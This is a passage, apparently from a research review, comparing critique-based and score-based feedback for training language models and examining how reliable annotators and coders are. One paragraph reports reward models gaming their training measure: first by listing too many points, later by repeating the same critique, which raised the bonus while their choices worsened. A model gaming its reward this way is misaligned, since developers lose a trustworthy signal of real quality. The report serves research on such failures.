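| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
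|---|---|---|
| Judge the critique without a human critique | 36 of 49 right | 24 of 49 right |
| Compare its main arguments with a human critique's | 45 of 49 right | 42 of 49 right |

The human critiques contained information that the judges could use, since GPT-5 mini did no better than chance without them. But Gemini's 45 correct verdicts came from a sample of only 49, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 81% to 97%. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a true rate of about 21% would produce the reported 26.10%.

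The researchers then used the comparison to train their own reward models, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the judge. A wrong choice earned 0, and a right choice earned 1 plus a bonus if the critique matched the human one. The similarity score ranged from 0 to 1, but training used only whether it was above 0.5, which reduced the comparison to at most one bit.

Suppose a person's main arguments are that the dose is wrong, the source is missing and the answer is clear. A model that mentions only the missing source and the clarity has a similarity of 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. It gets the full bonus, just like a model that also says the dose is wrong.

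Keeping the text of a human comment still has an advantage over reducing it to one bit in advance. Training generated eight critiques for each pair of responses, so the same comment could be used to judge each critique separately.

With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right response 63.4% of the time on average across seven test sets, compared with 61.6% for a model trained without it. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, and another model predicted the bonus for the rest. The researchers also trained a policy with each reward model. Four language models judged the answers, preferring those from the policy whose reward model used human critiques in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy's in 39.4%.

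The reward models also learned to exploit the measure. When the score counted only how many of the human's points a critique included, the model wrote far too many points. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalizes unmatched points. In long training runs, however, the model began repeating the same critique, and its bonus rose while its choices got worse. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition before comparing the arguments.

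## Training on the comment instead of a score

Since language models can read, a developer can put a critique into the model's input instead of turning it into a reward. Training then teaches the model to answer as if it had read the critique, even when it hasn't. Researchers have found several ways to do this, but most still use a score somewhere, and in nearly all the experiments a machine wrote the feedback.

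### Comments as instructions

Luo and colleagues train a model to write answers that fit a given comment. The model first answers a large set of questions, and a commenter writes feedback on each answer. Each training example consists of the feedback, then the question, then the answer. Training maximizes the average of

log P(answer | question, feedback)

This is ordinary next-word training. Bad answers are useful too, because they teach the model what kind of answer gets a comment like "the dose is wrong". After training, the developer puts a favorable comment such as "accurate and clear" in front of a new question, and the model writes an answer to match.

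With unlimited data, the trained model would give each answer a probability proportional to

P(answer | question) × P(favorable comment | question, answer)

where the first factor comes from the original model. Suppose that model gives the right dose 20% of the time, and the commenter writes "accurate and clear" about 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The products are 0.18 and 0.04, so the new model gives the right dose 0.18/0.22, or 82%, of the time. In a second stage, the model answers with a favorable comment in front, the commenter writes new feedback, and training continues on the new pairs.

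In the main experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote both a comment and a score for each answer, so the methods being compared learned from the same judge. The scalar method was GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards an answer for scoring above the average of other answers to the same question. On five sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27.0% before training, 38.4% after GRPO and 38.7% after training on the comments. The tie is unsurprising because the main thing to know about a mathematics answer is whether it is right, which a single bit can record.

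The model learned to tell comments apart. On one test, it got 68.5% of problems right after a favorable comment and 17.1% after one that called the answer incoherent. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the favorable comment.

Luo and colleagues still used scores. They used correctness to choose one right and one wrong answer per question for the first stage, and the scores to pick out the favorable comments. They also found that comments praising concise answers made the answers shorter and shorter. Filtering out comments about length stopped this, but a person still had to decide that those comments shouldn't count.

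### Rewards for individual words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, keep the location of a fault by giving every token, a word or piece of a word, its own reward. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and lists the phrases that the critique praises or faults. Tokens in praised phrases get +1, tokens in faulted phrases get −1, and the rest get 0. A reward model learns to produce the same kind of critique and list for new answers, and the policy trains on its output. The basic update is

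Σ (token's reward) × (direction that makes the token more likely)

The full algorithm also passes some of each reward back to earlier tokens. For the dosage critique, the wrong dose would get −1, and the clear sentences around it would get no penalty. The −1 would omit the critique's correction to 5 mg and its mention of the danger.

This amounts to coding with three codes and very small coding units, much as Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The policy never trains on the words of the critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that rewards for passages reduce the text to the same kind of numbers that ordinary reinforcement learning uses.

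Scoring parts of an answer separately does seem to help. On four programming tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Text2Grad averaged 66.1%, compared with 62.5% for PPO, a standard algorithm that used one score per answer. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, Text2Grad scored 34.7 and PPO 32.4. The gains disappeared when GPT-4o listed good and bad phrases without first writing out its reasoning. Text2Grad's results then fell to 59.2% and 28.6, both worse than PPO.

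The reward model found 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as faulty in programs, but only 43% in summaries and 22% in answers to general questions. Wang and colleagues argue that a missed fault only slows learning, while a reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy the wrong way. That is reasonable if the misses are random, but if the reward model regularly overlooks one kind of fault, such as wrong doses, the policy may never learn to avoid it. The reward model also raised false alarms. In general answers, more than half of the tokens it marked as faulty had no such mark from GPT-4o.

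### Learning from corrected answers

A model can often fix its answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer the first time. Song and colleagues therefore have the model answer a question, read a critique and answer again. They then train it to give the second answer to the original question, without the critique. The update is

(reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers) × (direction that makes the second answer more likely, given only the question)

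How much the model learns from its second answers depends on which average score is subtracted from theirs. Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right, and the critiques help the model get all the second answers right. Subtracting the average score of the second answers gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing. Subtracting the average score of the first answers gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critique, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly on its first attempt, without any critique.

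| Training | Logic puzzles | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with scores only | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| GRPO, with critiques before a second attempt | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Learning from corrected answers | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% |

The model's first attempts improved here because it was trained to answer without critiques. Seeing critiques during training had no effect on them. Predicting critiques may work only as an addition to other training, because when Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

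The critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner has. A critique can contain part of the solution, which a score can't, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without a second answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the model go through its first answer again with the feedback in its input. At each position, the feedback changes how likely the model considers each possible next token. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, so the loss is

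Σ KL( P(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ P(next token | question, feedback, answer so far) )

summed over the positions in the answer. Only the probabilities without feedback move; the others serve as a fixed target for that update.

Suppose the model gives "50" a 60% chance and "5" a 20% chance for the dose. After reading "It should be 5 mg", it gives them 5% and 90%. The signal for each token is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, which is ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.5 for "50" and ln(0.9/0.2) = +1.5 for "5". Even the finest of the three codebooks for this critique could not record the correct dose, but here the correct dose changes the policy directly. The update still uses numbers, but the model calculates one for each of about 100 candidate tokens at every position instead of one for the whole answer.

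Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming contest problems. The feedback was either a message from the program that ran the code, such as a division by zero on line 73, or a working solution if another of the model's attempts had succeeded. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its signals into one number per answer, so the content of the feedback helped even without separate signals for different parts of the answer.

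In shorter runs, error messages alone led to 39.9%, the model's own successful attempts alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. The messages were therefore most useful alongside a correct answer, and finding one requires a way to check answers. The method also depends on how well the model understands feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### When a better-informed model is a bad guide

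SDPO assumes that a model that has read the feedback is worth imitating. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that imitating such a model can make answers worse even if its own answers are better on average. Suppose that a model can give the right dose (worth 1), tell the user to ask a pharmacist (worth 0.5) or give a wrong dose (worth 0), and that reading feedback makes it more likely to name a dose.

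| | Right dose | Ask a pharmacist | Wrong dose | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| With feedback | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Without feedback, after a small SDPO-style update | 7.4% | 67.2% | 25.5% | 0.410 |

The update mainly lowers the probability of a referral to a pharmacist, where the gap is largest. More of that lost probability goes to the wrong dose than to the right one, because the model was already four times as likely to give the wrong dose.

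Agrawal and colleagues propose measuring the gap in the opposite direction, by how much probability the uninformed model gives to what the informed model would write. They prove that, under standard assumptions, small updates of this kind raise the average reward, and they report better results than SDPO and GRPO in science, programming and mathematics. Their proof shows that SDPO can fail but doesn't establish that it usually does.

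### The same feedback in different forms

Many of these comparisons change several things at once. A method that uses text may also have a better algorithm, a stronger critic or more precise information about where the fault is. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary only the form or detail of the feedback.

Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Learning from corrected answers then worked less well on both the logic puzzles and mathematics.

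In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared three levels of detail in feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each of 500 good answers, in four different ways, and write a short complaint in the style of a chat user. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model with 8 billion parameters then revised the answers.

| Complaint | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
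|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare "wrong", which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, gave roughly a third of the benefit of the full comment. The correction gave about a third of the benefit for the large model and nearly half for the small one. However, the experiment tested revision, and no model was trained on the complaints.

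*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared forms of feedback in training, though for simulated control tasks such as parking a car or closing a box with a robot arm. A program labeled each recorded action with the stage of the task, whether the action was good and how to adjust the movement. A small language model learned to predict these labels from the situation and the action. Training then penalized the policy if its action made the label of the expert's action less likely.

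For comparison, Yang and colleagues reduced the same labels to three categories or to a single reward. The table shows the average success rate over eight tasks for a simple policy and for a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

| Form of the label | Simple policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| Single reward | 73.3% | 78.0% |
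| Three categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Text | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Text did better than the single reward in almost every task, but categories sometimes did better than text. With the simple policy, categories scored 82.0% at closing the box, compared with 80.4% for text, but 75.6% at hammering a nail, compared with 99.2% for text. Results for a single task also varied a lot between training runs, sometimes by more than ten points.

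According to Yang and colleagues, the categories encode the same information as the text. If so, the text worked better because the policy could use it better, perhaps because a language model already relates similar phrases. A codebook can therefore hurt training even if it loses no information.

The wording of the labels also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the box-closing labels in more varied, human-like language without changing their meaning, the simple policy's success rate dropped from 80.4% to 68.0%, about halfway back to the 54.8% it reached without labels. The diffusion policy's success rate dropped from 69.2% to 62.0%, which was worse than with no labels. Human critiques vary at least as much, so their advantage over scores could be smaller than these experiments suggest.

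### Who wrote the feedback

| Method | Source of the feedback | Test | With scores | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Mathematics | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, then a model trained on its critiques | Programming | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Song and colleagues, corrected answers | A much larger model | MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | The program that ran the code, and the model's own solutions | Programming contests | 41.2% | 48.8% |
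| Yang and colleagues, simple policy | A labeling program | Control tasks | 73.3% | 79.2% |

No person wrote any of the feedback behind these results. A runtime error reliably shows what happened when the code ran, often with the line number. But a person may be wrong, vague or polite, or may want something that other users don't. SDPO would pull the policy toward a person's correction even if it was mistaken.

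Luo and colleagues tried to approximate this difference by having GPT-5-nano write some comments in the style of an ordinary user and others in the style of a professional reviewer. Training on the user-style comments gave an average of 32.8% in mathematics, compared with 35.3% for the reviewer-style ones. But the model wrote both comments in a single response, so the user-style ones were probably based on the same judgment of the answer. Real users are likely to make more mistakes.

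Some evidence comes from feedback written by people. The human teachers' messages in Sumers and colleagues' game produced useful rewards, and human critiques improved the reward models trained to match them, but both methods turned the text into numbers. The largest supply of human comments that developers could train on directly is in ordinary conversations with chatbots, and researchers disagree about how useful those comments are.

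### The dispute over feedback in chats

Chatbot users often react to a poor answer in their next message, for example by asking for labels on a chart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether such complaints improve training. Using conversations from the public collections LMSYS and WildChat, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. It saw the complaint in one version and only the original question in the other. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other.

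Both versions use the fact that a user complained, but only one uses what the user wrote. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the test, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench.

| Chats and model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
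| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already clearly state what the user wants. A model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

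Errors in identifying complaints may also have contributed. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which user messages were feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. But in conversations they had labeled in full, about four in ten of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were not feedback. So some of the messages treated as complaints in the training data were probably just the user's next question.

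Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the problem is how it is usually evaluated. They also started from real chats, but removed complaints that applied only to one user, such as when a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Slightly less than half of the complaints remained. Liu and colleagues trained on both user-specific and general complaints, which could have taught their models to give vegan recipes to users who hadn't asked for them.

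Two models, one large and one small, then revised 1,000 answers with and without the user's comment, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem. The comment raised the share that had from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the comment, it more often chose the one written without the comment.

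When only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. An evaluation will make feedback look useless if its judge can't recognize the improvement.

The figures for real chats are less reliable than they look. A person reviewed 65 of the checker's verdicts on whether an answer was repaired, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.24. The checker also used the user's comment as its standard, which favors a revision whose author had read the comment. The same checker decided which cases were decisive, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the checker's.

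The evidence from planted errors is stronger. The human check there reached a kappa of 0.81, but the judge chose the repaired answer in only 54.6% of the decisive cases for the large model. The judge could usually detect these errors. When it compared the original answers with copies that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original more than 96% of the time for each type of error. It failed after a model had rewritten both answers, and the revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style. The judge may have favored those changes and missed the error.

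This doesn't settle whether Liu and colleagues' models got worse or only seemed to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they didn't train any models. Their criticism also doesn't fully explain another of Liu and colleagues' results. When a reward model was given the complaint and compared new answers to the LMSYS questions, it preferred the answer written with the complaint only 48% of the time. A better test would be to train on filtered complaints and measure the results on tasks with checkable answers, where style can't influence the score.

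### No codebook to inspect

Training on the text of a comment avoids the losses that come from a limited list of codes, but the model still has to interpret the comment, and it leaves no record of its interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, the developer has no code definition to revise and no measure of agreement between coders that might have revealed the problem. SDPO's token probabilities show which words of an answer a comment affected, but not how the model interpreted the comment.

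Training on the comment can lose the severity of a mistake without anyone noticing. The strength of SDPO's signal depends on how much the comment changes the model's probabilities, not on how much harm the mistake could do. If the model gives both corrections the same probability, "It should be 5 mg" and "It should be 'its', not 'it's'" can produce equally strong signals. The loss in the first stage of Luo and colleagues' method also gives a comment about a deadly mistake no more weight than one about a typo.

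Training on the comment can also lose the intended audience. When a doctor asks for a source and the model adds one, Song and colleagues' method trains the model to give the new answer to the original question, which doesn't mention doctors. The model may then add sources for everyone, as it would if the feedback were coded with a codebook that has no field for the audience. Luo and colleagues' method keeps "for a doctor" in the input during training, but this helps later only if the developer includes those words in the favorable comment.

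Training on comments also resolves disagreement between annotators implicitly, rather than through a voting rule or veto that someone chose. If a pharmacist says the dose is wrong and two other people praise the answer, each comment produces its own update, and how much the warning counts depends on how strongly each comment moves the model's probabilities. A developer who wants the warning to outweigh the praise has to add a weight or a separate score for danger, and then needs a reliable way to tell which comments report a danger.

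## Which kind of reliability matters for training

Suppose a developer gives extra weight to comments that report a danger, and two coders agree on 98% of those codes. The developer still has to find out whether the same coder would assign the same codes next week, whether the codes match what the annotators meant, and whether the remaining mistakes would change the trained model's behavior.

Researchers have long used "reliability" loosely to cover several of these. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) cite a manual for labeling conversations that describes kappa as a test of accuracy, which it can't be because it only compares coders with each other. They also cite other researchers who link reliability to how objective the decisions are.

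### One good result doesn't guarantee the others

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) measured several kinds of reliability on the same task. Five experts graded 30 answers from an AI assistant for chemists on four qualities, and graded five of the answers twice. Weighted kappa was 0.69 between an expert's two gradings and 0.59 between different experts. Three runs of the same language model agreed much more closely than the five experts did, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from 0.76 for GPT-5 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.54 for the experts.

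One of the four qualities was whether the assistant had done as much as its role required. One expert marked a single answer as falling short, and another marked 13. Experts can interpret a rule this differently and still each apply their own interpretation consistently.

The same thing happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a delay, no rating moved by more than one point. But agreement between different people on similarity of meaning had an alpha of only 0.33.

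A coder can also be highly repeatable and mostly wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine people's scores and were 23 points too high on average. The people agreed with each other almost completely. Current models are far better judges than this one, but checking only its repeatability would not have revealed these errors.

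Even perfect labels don't guarantee a good reward model. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and an annotator who never made a mistake. The resulting reward model was still far from correct, partly because the labels covered too few of the possible combinations.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Random coding mistakes mostly shrink real differences. Suppose 40% of the critiques of model A's answers allege a factual error, compared with 20% for model B, and coders flip 10% of the codes at random. The coders then record an error in 42% of A's critiques (36% correctly and 6% by mistake) and 26% of B's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, or 80% of its real size. In general, if coders flip a share *e* of the codes,

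observed gap = (1 − 2e) × real gap

Model A still looks worse, and the developer can make up for the noise by collecting about 1.7 times as many critiques. Noise is a bigger problem for rare codes. If the real rates are 3% and 1%, the coders record 12.4% and 10.8%, and detecting the difference takes about eight times as many critiques as it would without noise.

Now suppose the coders mark every long critique as negative. If a fifth of the critiques are long and half of those are favorable, 10% of the codes are again wrong. But this time the reward model learns to give low scores to answers that get long critiques. The policy may start avoiding detailed answers to difficult questions, although no annotator objected to them.

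Agreement statistics can rank these two situations in the wrong order. Two coders who each flip 10% of the codes at random agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64 if half the critiques are negative. Two coders who both apply the rule about long critiques and make no other mistakes have a kappa of 1.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), tested how the two kinds of error affect a trained model. Researchers don't normally have the true labels, so Reidsma and Carletta simulated a dataset of 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels. They then added coding errors to produce versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored it once against the labels with errors and once against the true labels.

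With random errors, the network was more accurate than the usual test suggested, because it didn't reproduce much of the noise and the test counted some of its right answers as wrong. If the simulated coders instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low kappas, the usual test then overstated the network's accuracy because it counted those mistakes as correct.

The kappa below which the test became too generous depended on how well the feature predicted the label. When the relationship was very strong, that threshold was about 0.55. When it was weak, the test could be too generous even at kappas above 0.8, Krippendorff's usual standard. Krippendorff had proposed that standard for studies that correlate two variables, and only for random disagreement.

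Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements by taking only the items on which two coders differ and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. This test doesn't work for a yes-or-no code, because coders who disagree always give opposite answers. A team can instead check whether disagreements are concentrated in long, polite or technical critiques, and whether the same coder usually says yes. Neither check can detect a mistake that both coders make.

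### Asking the same person twice

The simulation had a true label for every item. An annotator may not have a settled opinion for a label to capture.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Not all the changes were reversals, since people could also switch to "about the same".

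Because of these results, the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them. People repeated their own strong preferences at a similar rate, 73.9%, but a model could score higher than that. If someone picks their usual favorite with probability p, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, a 73.9% match rate implies that a model that always predicted each person's usual favorite could be right up to about 85% of the time. All these figures are rough because they come from only ten people.

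Averaged judgments can be much more consistent than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was about 0.97. So inconsistency in individual judgments needn't do much harm if it is random and a project has enough judgments to average.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the inconsistency in human feedback isn't random. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seem to have answered without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for feedback data: repeating a question later, rewording it,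 changing the order of the options, and asking related questions to see whether the answers are consistent.

They applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100.

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points. One annotatorरated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

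This classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They treated the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a reason to like or dislike it. But the annotator might have meant 100 as "nothing wrong with it" and 50 as "nothing special", although the score of 10 is harder to explain. The researchers also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so they don't show how common such differences are.

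More broadly, they estimate that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. This probably overstates instability, because the researchers matched pairs by prompt, and two answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores. In more than half of the 136 conflicting pairs they examined, the responses weren't identical.

The rewording check on PluriHarms is more informative. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of people had gaps that large, but the individual changes mostly cancelled out, leaving almost identical averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, the wording shifted the group's average, which was 79.6 for one and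 64.7 for the other, so a reward model could learn to react to the wording.

None of these checks can detect a stable misunderstanding. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive."

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistent annotators are also more lenient, averaging ratings across annotators won't remove their effect.

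However, the filter measured consistency across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, not across repeated or reworded questions. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every request about self-harm a 95 looks more consistent than someone who carefully distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous one. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen requests with different levels of harm, so the filter may have removed some of the most discerning annotators.

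They had also favored borderline requests, for which one or two votes can change the majority. The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when the whole panel came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when it came from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 is only 11.3%, but the two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine both comparisons.

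The result shows that verdicts on borderline requests depend a great deal on which annotators a project keeps. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Some inconsistency also reflects ambivalence. One PRISM annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54. The answer was balanced but avoided the question, and a person could reasonably give more weight to either quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference worth learning. If such people were removed, the reward would reflect only those with firm opinions, and contested questions would look settled.

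This objection is persuasive for the Kanye West question but much less so for the greeting. Repeating questions can help distinguish ambivalence from carelessness, because an ambivalent person should waver on difficult questions but not on obvious failures. One annotator scored a response that only repeated the user's prompt as 1 one time and 47 another, which looks like carelessness.

Critiques have an advantage here. If an annotator writes "balanced, but it dodges the question," a coder can keep both points, even if the annotator would have given a different score on another day.

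Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

### Why annotators disagree with each other

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues asked how much disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes. They looked at pairs of responses for which annotators had chosen different winners, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight. The remaining pairs made up 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The table shows the most common reasons they identified for the disagreements, and a pair could have several.

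| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences. That is plausible, but each person judged each pair only once, so the data can't separate lasting tastes from choices the same person might have reversed three days later.

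Ordinary reward models treat many of these contested pairs as if they had a clear winner. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

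Even when models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, the gap between a model's two scores was still slightly worse than guessing at identifying contested pairs, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, with AUCs of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref model was as good as an ordinary one at predicting which response people preferred, while the HelpSteer2 model was slightly worse (65.9%, compared with 68.3%).

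Later work has tried predicting each person's judgment separately. On PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that adapting models to individual annotators consistently improved predictions of their harm ratings, though considerable error remained. This approach relies on each annotator's views being stable enough for a model to learn.

### Should coders agree at all?

Many qualitative researchers don't consider agreement between coders a sensible goal. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used method called reflexive thematic analysis, argue that a researcher's background and judgment are part of the analysis. On their view, high agreement may only show that the coders received the same training. A coder who has cared for a sick parent might notice fear in a comment about a medicine, while a colleague reads the same comment as a complaint about style.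 A procedure designed to produce agreement could discard the first coder's observation.

Wan and colleagues apply this argument to feedback data. They recommend paying annotators for interpretations as well as labels, letting them add their own labels, and asking about their reasons, values and experiences. They also suggest that researchers try the task themselves first, to anticipate how people might read it differently. These proposals are untested. Their card-skimming example comes from an Anthropic dataset whose annotators received no definition of "harmful". Wan and colleagues reasonably warn that such labels can merge different kinds and severities of harm into one score.

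Developers still need a repeatable procedure for coding training data. A researcher who reads an interview in an unusual way can explain that reading in an article, but a reward is only a number and can't include an explanation. If that number depends on who coded the critique, the policy learns partly from differences between coders. Developers also have to code next month's critiques the same way as this month's, or they can't tell whether a new model is better. Wan and colleagues themselves say that labeling projects don't need the interpretive depth of qualitative research.

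The two positions can be reconciled, because a procedure can be repeatable even when coders disagree. Suppose three out of five coders find "possible harm" in a comment, and other groups of five would split in about the same way. The 60% figure is then repeatable, and it shows that the comment is ambiguous. A majority vote would hide that ambiguity by turning the split into a definite "yes".

Keeping the distribution of codes has limits. If 60% of all possible coders would assign a code, the share in a group of five will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, so the distribution is more useful across many critiques than for any one of them. It also needs to stay separate from disagreement between annotators. And it doesn't expose a misreading that all the coders share.

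### Checking codes with the people who wrote the comments

Annotators know best what they meant by a comment. If one made a tentative remark about the dose, only that person can say whether they were being polite or were unsure. A project can show annotators the codes for their comments and ask what is wrong or missing.

Annotators may approve codes too easily, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped annotators' preferences and found that they didn't notice the change, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Annotators may also miss codes that misrepresent what they meant.

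A project can estimate how often annotators accept wrong codes by planting some. If annotators reject 6% of the ordinary codes but catch only 60% of the planted mistakes, the real error rate is probably closer to 10%, assuming they rarely reject correct codes and the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones. Alternatively, annotators can code some of their own comments without suggestions, soon after writing them. This also reveals points the coders left out, which are easy to overlook when checking a list.

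### Correcting machine codes with an expert sample

When a language model codes all the critiques, experts can code a random sample and use it to correct the totals:

corrected rate = model's rate for all critiques + (experts' rate − model's rate) in the sample

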